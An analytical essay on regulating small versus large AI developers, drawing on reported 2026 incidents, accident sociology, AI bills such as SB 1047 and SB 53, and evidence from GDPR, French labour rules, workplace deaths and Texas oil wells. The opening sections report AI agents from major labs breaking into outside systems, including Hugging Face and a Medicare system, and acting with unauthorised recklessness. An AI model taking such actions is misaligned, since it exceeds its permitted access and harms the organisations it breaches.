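In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. Anthropic took about three months or more to find the earliest of its three breaches, then three days to report it. Faster disclosure would have helped the Australian government, but better monitoring would have saved more time in every case.

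### Why large organisations miss warnings

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems will have serious accidents however good their staff are. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly sets off the next and leaves little time to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways.

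The Hugging Face incident fits this description fairly well. Thousands of agents that should have worked separately affected one another through an internal service, which OpenAI had set up partly to limit direct contact with the internet. A team that runs one model on a few machines has a simpler system, which it may be able to understand completely. Perrow's theory therefore gives a reason to expect more of these accidents at large labs.

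But other researchers dispute how inevitable such accidents are. Todd La Porte and colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are also complex and tightly coupled, and found that they could run for long periods with very few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training, backup checks and staff at every rank who could raise an alarm. A large lab can afford all of these. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is an attempt to loosen the coupling by stopping the activity while people work out what is happening.

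Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven people. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. The design didn't allow for such damage, but the shuttle had come back safely each time, so they analysed the damage and accepted the risk. After several flights it looked normal to them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The standard moves a little with each decision, so it can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

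There are hints of the same process at the AI labs. Anthropic had described milder forms of its models' recklessness in earlier publications, before the same tendency led to break-ins. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which kept the tasks in use too long. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had evidence of unauthorised behaviour but let the test continue. This doesn't prove that staff had grown used to the danger, since many alarms are false and staff who stopped a test at every alarm would get little done.

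Small teams can drift in this way too, but in a large organisation the people who see a warning may also be far from those who can act on it. In a team of six, everyone would probably have heard about the message board in May, but the team might have had no monitoring tool to raise the alert in June. Small and large developers may therefore miss errors for opposite reasons. Wealth and regulation don't ensure that warnings reach the people who can act on them, as Boeing found with its 737 MAX. A good score for a written safety framework doesn't show that the on-call staff know when to stop a test.

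Competition adds to the pressure. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when rivals' capabilities are public, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Anthropic adopted a roughly similar rule in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One defense of the change is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But if several labs reason this way, close competition will keep them all developing when a pause would be most useful. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace.

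### What the labs can say for themselves

The public knows about most of these breaches because large labs looked for and reported them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day on the search, using about 7,000 specialised processors. At that rate, a startup would spend a yearly budget of $20 million within 40 days. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't sent its email.

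However, the labs began most of this searching only after an outsider had caught one of them, though they had the resources to start earlier. Hugging Face detected and announced the attack on its systems. OpenAI then found that its own agents were responsible, and its announcement prompted Anthropic's review. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the other breaches might have stayed hidden for much longer.

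Much of the danger also came from safety testing. Labs switch off a model's safeguards in these tests to learn the worst it could do before they release it. A developer that never tests its model for hacking skills can't have an accident during a hacking test, but it may release a dangerous model without knowing. It would be unfair to count the accident against a lab that tests and nothing against a developer that doesn't. This defence is weaker for the Medicare breach, where the agent's task was to research medical spending.

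Large labs can survive pauses in their work that would be much harder for a startup with a year's cash. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its account in late August. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

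These pauses followed public embarrassment, so they are weak evidence of what a lab would do about a danger that only its own staff had noticed. Anthropic's actions in April are better evidence. Before anyone had discovered the breaches, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and stopped using those tasks until it had fixed them. The freeze delayed Anthropic's work and prevented some flawed training, but it didn't uncover the open connection at Irregular.

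### Why incident counts don't give an error rate

Nearly all the publicly reported cases come from large labs, which makes these companies look far worse than small developers. But the number of published incidents depends on more than carelessness:

**Published incidents = risky actions × chance of an uncaught error per action × share found × share published**

Suppose a large lab causes ten breaches a year, and a group of small developers together causes ten. The lab finds and publishes eight of its breaches, while the small developers find and publish one of theirs. Counting published reports would make the lab look eight times as dangerous, even though both caused the same number of breaches. If the lab also took a hundred times as many risky actions, its breach rate per risky action would be a hundredth of theirs.

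Even with good records, the rate depends on what one counts. Anthropic's first report described six bad runs out of 141,006 in which the model could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. A fourth breach brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts, which would make the rate about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is much lower only because the wider search included many transcripts in which a breach was never likely. The number of failures also depends on how one counts, since the Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700 agents that each did something wrong.

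For the same reason, OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations don't show that it is many times as careless as Anthropic, which found four breaches. OpenAI may have run more agents with internet access, or it may have notified people about milder events. Anthropic's wider search ruled out only further cases of similar or worse severity. Its first search also missed one of the four breaches, so even a lab searching hard can miss breaches.

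Accident figures for small developers barely exist, because hardly anyone collects them. ComplexDiscovery mentions a milder case in which a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI fetched test answers from a website it should not have been able to reach. The lack of more reports could mean that small developers had no accidents, that they ran few risky tests, or that nobody looked. Victims can't be relied on to report accidents either. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and a small developer with no monitoring would not have known to tell them.

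The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a rule. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, into the causes of serious misbehaviour by AI agents. A fair comparison would require small and large developers to report on the same terms, including how many risky tests they ran and how thoroughly they searched the results.

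## The case for sparing small developers from regulation

Most people who want to exempt small developers argue that rules would cost a small developer far more, relative to its size, than a large lab, and would prevent few serious accidents, because most small developers have no system that could cause one. If the cost drove startups out of business, the companies behind most of the known incidents of 2026 would also face less competition. Supporters of an exemption generally don't claim that small developers are unusually careful.

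### Investors against SB 1047

Startup investors made this case in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to certify before training that the model wouldn't provide certain hazardous capabilities. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the bill a "disastrous regressive tax on AI innovation". He expected large companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to shape its definitions while small companies and academics went unheard. He predicted that most startups would then move to friendlier states or countries. He wanted the law to punish people who misuse models and to place no liability on those who build them.

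Midha also predicted that the compute threshold would soon cover small developers. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million and the price of computing halves every two years. After four years the same run costs $25 million, which many startups could afford. Midha also cited better algorithms, but these have the opposite effect because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. A model as capable as today's best could then fall below the threshold. LawAI warned the California working group about this, and added that a threshold could both cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

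Contrary to an example in Midha's interview, the bill would not have treated the Macintosh G4, a computer from the 1990s, as a national security threat. The bill's threshold was based on the total number of operations used to train a model, and a computer that performs a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to reach 10^26. However, US export controls did at first restrict sales of the G4 to some countries because it exceeded a fixed limit on speed, so it is a fair example of how quickly such limits go out of date.

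State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said "We're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He announced an amendment that would limit the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million to train. The amendment largely addresses the worry about cheaper computing, since a startup that reached 10^26 operations for $25 million would be exempt. Midha objected that nobody had settled what counts as a training cost. Most of his questions, such as whether to include salaries, matter only to developers who already spend nearly $100 million. His question about fine-tuning matters more to small developers, because a team of five could alter a model that cost someone else $100 million while spending very little itself.

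Ari Kagan, whose organisation sponsored the bill, responded to the proposal to punish only misuse by saying that the catastrophes in question are already illegal, and that the law won't stop a terrorist group that wants to cause one. Midha thought such scenarios were "largely science fiction" and that models were highly unlikely to go rogue. This view was easier to believe in 2024 than after the break-ins of 2026, though the break-ins involved the largest labs' models and did far less harm than the bill's supporters feared.

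### The Little Tech campaign

Two weeks after Midha's interview, the founders of his firm turned the argument into a political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They call bad government policy the biggest threat to technology startups, or "Little Tech", and say that successful companies use regulation to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". Economists call it regulatory capture when established firms gain influence over their industry's rules and use them to keep competitors out. Andreessen and Horowitz promised to back politicians of either party who support startups and to oppose those who don't.

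The firm, also known as a16z, repeated the argument in its recommendations for the federal government's AI action plan. It asked for rules that let startups compete with companies that have "deeper pockets", and warned that the United States might otherwise lose its lead to China. It noted that investors had funded more than 5,000 new AI startups in the country between 2013 and 2023. Most of these probably build products on other companies' models, so a law about training powerful models wouldn't apply to them.

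Andreessen Horowitz makes money when startups succeed, and Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that the firm mainly wants to protect its investments from consumer protection law. The firm's financial interest doesn't make the case for sparing small developers wrong. But Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the firm's American Innovators Network also opposed an Illinois bill, SB 315, that applies only to the largest developers. The network may have feared that later laws would extend the same duties to startups, but its opposition suggests that protecting small developers isn't its only goal.

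### Sacks and the line at 10^25

In October 2025, when Sacks was the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic, a large lab, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. In September 2026, he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

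Sacks was more specific in a post of October 2026. He conceded that some ideas in the federal bill Anthropic had drafted "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St., but he asked whether the bill's compute threshold of 10^25 operations was still the frontier. By his own figure for the leading models, the threshold is about a hundred times too low. EconoTimes reports that he expected it to cover developers of less capable systems, who would pay for safeguards designed for more advanced ones.

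This objection is strong against a rule that tests only compute, but the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June also tests a developer's finances. It covers a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations only if the developer's yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. A startup with revenue of $20 million and a research budget of $50 million would be exempt however much computing it used. The framework would cover a well-funded startup with little revenue only once its research spending passed $1 billion, and by then it could afford the paperwork.

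Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft bill as a "translation" of this framework into legislative language, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Sacks's claim that the draft would "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley looks exaggerated if it keeps both tests, but he has a point if it drops the financial one. Baker Botts attributes the financial limits to the framework and doesn't say whether the draft repeats them.

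The rules could also reach small developers more slowly. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may make sense as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. If the agency adopted such a threshold and dropped the financial test, it would be covering small developers on purpose, because their models had become dangerous. Sacks would probably still object to the cost, but he could no longer say the rules targeted harmless models.

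### What compliance costs

Safety tests have fixed costs that take a larger share of a small developer's revenue, which gives small developers a reason to skip the tests and also makes a legal duty to run them relatively more expensive. An entrepreneur at LaunchLemonade, an AI company, wrote in Observer that early-stage companies' spending on compliance can sometimes rival what they invest in the product. The entrepreneur gives no figures and advises companies to build compliance in from the start, which is easier for a new company than for one that has to convert old systems.

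The best-known estimates of compliance costs come from a dispute over the European Union's AI Act. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to put one high-risk AI system into use, or 40% of its yearly profit if its profit margin were 10%. The European Commission's own estimate was much lower. It expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total.

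Both sides drew on the same study for the Commission. Most of Mueller's €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system, the documented procedures a firm uses to check its own work. Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the study, replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that many firms already have such a system and wouldn't have to pay for another. They added that only a minority of AI applications would count as high-risk.

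The reply shows that €400,000 isn't a typical cost, but it doesn't remove the problem for startups, because they are the firms least likely to have written procedures already. A €330,000 quality management system would take 3.3% of a €10 million turnover and less than 0.01% of a €5 billion one. However, neither estimate shows what a small developer of a powerful model would pay, because both concern a 2021 draft of the Act, written before lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models. The draft's most expensive duties applied to uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

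### What happened after the GDPR

Economists have measured the effects of an earlier European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and governs the use of personal data. It applies to small firms as well as large ones, with few exceptions, so its effects are evidence of what can happen when a law doesn't spare small firms.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) examined the effect of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by comparing firms in 61 countries by how much their industries sold to the EU. Profits fell by about 8% among the exposed firms. The fall was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's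 app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

The law also helped the largest suppliers, at least for a while. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, though it persisted in advertising.

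These findings support the claim that a uniform rule can hurt small firms and help large ones. They don't transfer directly to AI developers, because the GDPR covered ordinary business activity at a huge number of firms, while a law on frontier models would affect few developers. An exemption would also spare the small ones the direct cost. Lower profits also don't show that a law is bad, since some of the lost business may have depended on misusing people's data.

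Even if exempt, small AI developers could lose customers as the websites' small suppliers did. Sites dropped those suppliers partly because they didn't want to answer for someone else's mistakes. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a large lab that publishes a safety framework and hires outside evaluators, even if the law exempts smaller competitors. Some startups might therefore follow the rules voluntarily to win customers. The essay in Observer predicts this and calls compliance a "commercial differentiator".

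### Who would gain from the rules

Large companies have not consistently pushed for regulation that covers startups, as would be expected if it were mainly a way to shut startups out. Wiener noted that big technology companies had not welcomed SB 1047. The trade association TechNet and the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, opposed it. Anthropic supported SB 53, the later bill that became California's current law, but its chief executive, Amodei, defended the exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million as a protection for startups. Anthropic had earlier suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. It now proposes $500 million, which would exempt more of its potential competitors.

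Anthropic has a lot of influence over the debate. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* concedes that rules often help established companies, and suggests that Facebook once asked for regulation to shift responsibility for its failings onto lawmakers. But it argues that Anthropic is sincere because the company has worried about safety since its founding.

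A sincere company can still write rules that suit it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* argues that Anthropic's draft makes it too hard for the government to block a dangerous model, which "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests". This is a different kind of regulatory capture from the one Sacks describes, because weak rules would benefit the labs they cover without necessarily hurting startups.

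A law requiring an outside evaluation before each release could hurt startups if few evaluators were qualified. Waiting six months for an evaluation would use up half the money of a startup with a year's funding, while a large lab could avoid the wait by keeping an evaluator on contract. This could affect any startup the law covers, including one that has just outgrown an exemption.

### New entrants and weaker models

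People who think existing AI companies are careless sometimes found their own. Anthropic began as a small company whose founders had left OpenAI. A costly licensing system at the time might have kept out a competitor that later called for stronger safety laws. Exempting small developers makes it easier for similar companies to start.

However, an exemption helps careless founders as much as careful ones, and a company's founding purpose may not last. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually increases the risk, even if its founders meant well, because they face the same pressure to win. The argument therefore holds only if new companies raise the industry's standards more than they intensify its competition, which nobody has shown.

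The exemption is easier to defend on the grounds that most small developers' models can't do much damage, so a rule for all of them would mostly burden harmless firms. An exemption avoids that burden but also exempts any small developer that does have a dangerous system. Its defenders therefore have to show either that no such developers exist yet or that regulators have no affordable way to find them.

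### Staying below the line

One drawback of exemptions is that they give a firm just below the threshold a reason not to grow. Economists have studied this closely in France, where many labor laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. During the period studied, firms that reached that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and faced stricter rules on layoffs.

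Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusually large number just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, where additional labor rules begin to apply. To estimate what the rules cost employers, they modeled an economy in which better managers run larger firms. In the model, some managers who would otherwise employ slightly more than 50 people stop at 49 to avoid the rules, while those who run much larger firms accept them. The estimate is based on the number of firms missing just above the threshold.

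Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated that French labor rules for firms with 50 or more employees cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. The loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP in their main case, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, and small firms gained. But some firms may have stayed below 50 employees only in what they reported, since Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found that the number of firms drops much less at that threshold in social security records than in tax records.

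The same incentive exists at California's revenue threshold, but it probably affects few AI developers. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year and a developer keeps 20% of any extra revenue as profit. It needs $25 million of extra revenue to pay for compliance, so only a developer whose revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $525 million gains by staying below the threshold. A startup that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in less than a month, so few founders would stop growing to avoid the cost. The French estimate of economic damage doesn't apply here, since much of that damage came from wages that couldn't adjust.

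A compute threshold is easier to stay under. A developer that planned to use 5% more than 10^26 operations could avoid the rules by shortening its training run slightly, which would probably make the model only a little less capable. It could then improve the model by other means. This distortion is more worrying for safety because the developer escapes the rules while its model stays almost as dangerous.

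*More on SB 53*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, points out that size thresholds can also favor large companies, which can avoid a rule by outsourcing the regulated work to exempt suppliers. It adds that California's revenue threshold counts all of a company's income, so it could apply to a bank or retailer that trained its own frontier model. About 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. The essay predicts that nearly all of them will license a model instead because training one is so expensive, so the effect on them is likely to be small.

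### Revenue doesn't measure danger

The same essay, *More on SB 53*, also makes the main objection to an exemption based on revenue. It argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". SB 53 is supposed to reduce risks that come from a model's abilities, and a developer's revenue has no effect on those. The author opposes this kind of AI regulation and thinks the law's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. But someone who accepts the law's reasoning should want it to cover every developer of a sufficiently powerful model.

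In the bill's findings, which the essay quotes, the California legislature stated that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation might then be necessary. The essay advises companies that rely on the exemption to expect it to shrink or disappear.

Defenders of the exemption can reply that revenue is meant to measure whether a developer can afford to comply, not how much danger it poses. Requiring a developer to publish a safety framework and report on risks does little good if it has nobody to do the work, and may only push it to copy someone else's document. *More on SB 53* grants that there is a practical case for sparing small firms, because expensive duties could protect established companies from competition.

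Revenue is also a poor measure of a developer's capacity to comply. Safe Superintelligence had no revenue in July 2026 but had raised billions of dollars, so it could afford to comply with any of these laws. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would fix most of this problem. It would still miss a developer with little money and a dangerous model, but cheaper forms of regulation may suit such a developer better.

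The other, political reply is that a narrow law that passes protects the public better than a broad one that fails. *More on SB 53* attributes the exemption to Wiener's coalition-building. SB 53 became law the year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the exemption may not have made the difference, because SB 53 also dropped the earlier bill's rules on how developers build their models. Newsom had also objected to SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models, an objection that SB 53 did not address. The Illinois bill gives the political argument more support, because it covered only the largest developers, won endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, and passed the state's House unanimously.

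## Whether smaller firms have more accidents in other industries

Governments have counted deaths and pollution in older industries for decades. Researchers can use these records to test whether small firms cause more harm for the amount of work they do, and whether a shortage of money is the reason. The answer to the first question depends on whether "small" describes the workplace or the company that owns it.

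### Deaths at work

*Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares 17,481 deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2001 with the number of people employed. The researchers chose deaths because employers often fail to report minor injuries. They took the deaths from the investigation files of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. These files leave out most road crashes and assaults. The researchers left construction out of their main comparisons because the records don't reliably show how many builders work at sites of each size.

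An establishment is a single workplace, as distinct from the firm that owns it. A warehouse with eight workers is a small establishment whether a local family or a national chain owns it. Earlier studies had found more deaths and serious injuries at small establishments, but hadn't shown whether this was due to the size of the workplace or the size of the firm. Small workplaces usually belong to small firms, since a firm with ten employees can't have a workplace with a hundred. To separate the two effects, the researchers sorted deaths by both establishment size and firm size, and calculated a death rate for each combination.

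Small manufacturers appear more dangerous whether size is measured by establishment or by firm. Yearly deaths per 100,000 workers fell with establishment size, from 8.1 at establishments with fewer than 20 workers to 1.1 at those with 1,000 or more. They also fell with firm size, from about 7 to 1.3. The pattern is less simple when the two measures are combined.

| Employees in the whole firm | Deaths per 100,000 workers a year, sites with 1–19 workers | Deaths per 100,000 workers a year, sites with 20–49 workers | Total deaths at all the firms' sites, 1992–2001 |
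|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 6.9 | – | 862 |
| 20–49 | 33.1 | 2.3 | 394 |
| 50–99 | 25.8 | 5.9 | 381 |
| 100–249 | 21.4 | 4.4 | 465 |
| 250–499 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 318 |
| 500–999 | 22.2 | 3.8 | 275 |
| 1,000 or more | 7.7 | 2.3 | 1,185 |

Among workplaces with fewer than 20 workers, those owned by the smallest firms had the lowest death rate. The highest rates were at small sites owned by firms with 20 to 999 employees, where workers died two to five times as often as at similar sites owned by smaller or larger firms. But in firms of every size, the smallest sites were more dangerous than those with 20 to 49 workers. Large firms therefore look safe mainly because they have large workplaces. The patterns were similar in transport, wholesale trade and services, but not in retail.

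RAND's press release on these results (2006) called small, single-location workplaces "among the safest places to work". That is true only in comparison with other small workplaces. Their death rate in manufacturing was three times the sector average and six times the rate at the largest plants. The study's summary stresses that the smallest establishments had the highest death rates. Both claims are consistent with the same table, because the press release compares small workplaces under different owners, while the summary compares workplaces of different sizes.

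Logging accounts for part of the danger at small firms. US statistics at the time counted it as manufacturing, and it is very dangerous work that tiny firms often do. Without logging, the smallest firms' death rate was 3.3, against an average of about 2 for the rest of manufacturing. Some of the figures for mid-sized firms are also based on few deaths, such as the rate of 14.7, which comes from 24 deaths in ten years.

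Mendeloff suggested that small single-site firms do fairly well because the owner is often on the premises and may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager would. He and his colleagues admitted they had no earlier evidence for this. If they are right, a mid-sized firm's small site may be dangerous because it has neither the owner's attention nor the safety specialists of a large plant. RAND cites a survey from the early 1980s in which only 2% of workplaces with 8 to 99 workers employed safety or industrial hygiene staff, compared with 59% of those with 500 or more. Another study found safety training at 28% of plants in the smaller group and 81% in the larger.

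An AI startup whose founder sits beside the engineers resembles a small single-site firm, while a detached team at a 300-person company resembles a small site owned by a mid-sized firm. The death rates give more reason to worry about the detached team than about the startup.

### What the death rates leave open

A second analysis by the same researchers used data on inspections and deaths in the more hazardous manufacturing industries between 1984 and 1995, which let them adjust for trade unions and distance from a city. Small sites were again more dangerous. In firms with more than 1,000 employees, people at sites with 20 to 49 workers had 4.9 times the risk of people at sites with 250 to 499. But at every size of site, the largest firms had a higher death rate than the smallest ones, whereas in the first analysis the largest firms had been safer at bigger sites. So there is strong evidence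 that small workplaces are dangerous, but only weak evidence that small firms are.

Small workplaces may also do different work from large ones. A steel mill with 50 workers probably doesn't make the same things in the same way as one with 1,000. When the researchers compared sites within 29 narrowly defined industries, the smallest sites still had the highest death rate in 21 of them. But within the manufacturing industries, the death rate at the smallest sites was typically about five times the rate at the largest, down from more than seven times across manufacturing as a whole. Differences in the work done within each industry could explain some of the remaining gap.

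However, small workplaces report relatively few minor injuries that require time off work, and the researchers suspected that many go unreported. In California, workplaces with fewer than 20 workers accounted for 52% of reported deaths but only 38% of reported hospitalisations. A death is harder to hide than a broken arm, which may never be reported to a regulator. Small AI developers' minor failures may also go unreported.

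Weaker oversight may explain some of the deaths at small workplaces. OSHA exempts workplaces with fewer than 11 workers from routine inspections. Investigators found serious breaches of safety rules in a similar share of deaths at small and large sites, though in some states the share was somewhat larger at small sites. Since small sites had far more deaths per worker, they also had far more deaths per worker that involved a breach.

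It is less clear that more inspections would have helped. RAND cites research by Gray and Mendeloff, who found that inspections prevented a larger share of injuries at workplaces with fewer than 100 workers than at bigger ones, but only when inspectors found serious breaches and imposed penalties. Inspections without penalties had no effect or even a harmful one, perhaps because managers took them as a sign that all was well. Death rates at the exempt workplaces also fell at least as fast as those elsewhere.

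Manufacturers with 1,000 or more employees had a lower death rate than those with fewer than 20, but they had more deaths over the ten years, 1,185 against 862, because they employed about seven times as many people. Across all industries except construction, the smallest firms had slightly more deaths than the largest, 3,019 against 2,813. In construction, 43% of the deaths were at the smallest firms and 5% at the largest. Outside construction, a regulator who wanted to prevent as many deaths as possible would need to address both groups.

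### Oil wells in Texas

The death rates don't show whether a lack of money makes firms careless. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, tested this on oil and gas producers in Texas. An old well can leak into groundwater unless its owner plugs it. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the well is orphaned and the state may have to pay to plug it. Many Texas producers were judgment-proof, meaning they could not have paid for serious damage. Four-fifths of the state's producers had yearly revenue below about $1 million, while the largest took in $2.3 billion.

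In June 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond or an equivalent guarantee, which worked as insurance for damage that the firm's own assets wouldn't cover. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based each firm's premium on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. Poor firms with bad records therefore had to pay high premiums, improve or leave the industry, while rich firms had little reason to change because they would already have had to pay for their own mistakes.

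Texas phased in the rule in a way that made its effects easier to measure. Every producer had to renew its licence once a year, in a month assigned by the regulator, and the rule applied to each firm from its first renewal in or after March 2002. A firm with a March renewal had to comply eleven months before one with a February renewal. Firms with different renewal months were similar in output and number of leases, so Boomhower could compare the output of firms already covered by the rule with the output of firms not yet covered, in the same month and at the same oil price, as his *Online Appendix* describes.

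He compared pollution and firms' departures from the industry in the years before and after the change. The table gives the share of producers active before 1997 that left in each year, counted from March to February.

| Size of producer by output | Left in 2001–02 | Left in 2002–03, as the rule took effect | Left in 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
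| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Many of the smallest firms left, while the rule had little effect on the largest. The smallest 80% of producers also cut their output by about 5% on average when the rule began to apply to them. Licence renewal had no measurable effect on output in the three years before and after the rule was phased in. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

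Orphan wells became much rarer after the change. In the three years before it, small producers that left the industry abandoned about 0.09 wells for every lease they had operated. That was roughly five times the figure for the largest fifth of producers, though the ratio ranges from about three to thirteen depending on how many years are included. The small firms' figure then fell by two-thirds, while the large firms' figure changed too little to distinguish from chance. However, leaving a well unplugged is often a decision not to pay for plugging it, rather than an error that a check missed.

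Violations of water protection rules are better evidence about day-to-day care. They fell by a third among the smallest 80% of producers, after adjusting for the number of leases each firm ran. The number of blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69% across the state. Boomhower couldn't reliably match all the blowouts to firms, so he couldn't show that small producers caused the fall.

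Other changes in those years, such as better equipment or a shift in oil prices, could also have improved conditions. But a general improvement would probably have reached large producers too, and their rule breaches didn't change noticeably. Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such reform, and still found a 51% fall in blowouts relative to Louisiana. The other rules that the Texas regulator introduced at the time were mostly procedural.

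The study is the strongest evidence from any of these industries that small firms take less care because they can't pay for the harm they do. But the insurance requirement didn't make every small firm careful. According to the American Economic Association, those with the worst environmental records left the market, which accounts for some of the improvement. The public benefited either way, but a founder who fears that compulsory insurance would close her company could cite the same figures as evidence.

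Large firms may also contribute to the problem. A rich company can sell an ageing well to a poor one, which may go bankrupt before the well needs plugging. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed wells in four states as they changed owners. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of their work, reports that 8% of wells change operators in a typical year. Five years after a large firm had sold an idle well to a small one, the well was about nine percentage points less likely to be plugged than one a large firm had kept.

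Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. Small firms may have lower running costs, so they can keep a weak well going for longer, and wells sold to them are more likely to stay in production. Still, counting every orphan well against its last owner will make large firms look better than they deserve. A similar problem would arise if a large lab released an open-weight model, a small team altered it, and the altered model was involved in an accident.

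Compulsory insurance didn't end the problem in Texas. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* that the bill for plugging the state's orphan wells and cleaning up around them had reached a record $202 million. He attributes the rise to more orphan wells, deeper wells and higher costs.

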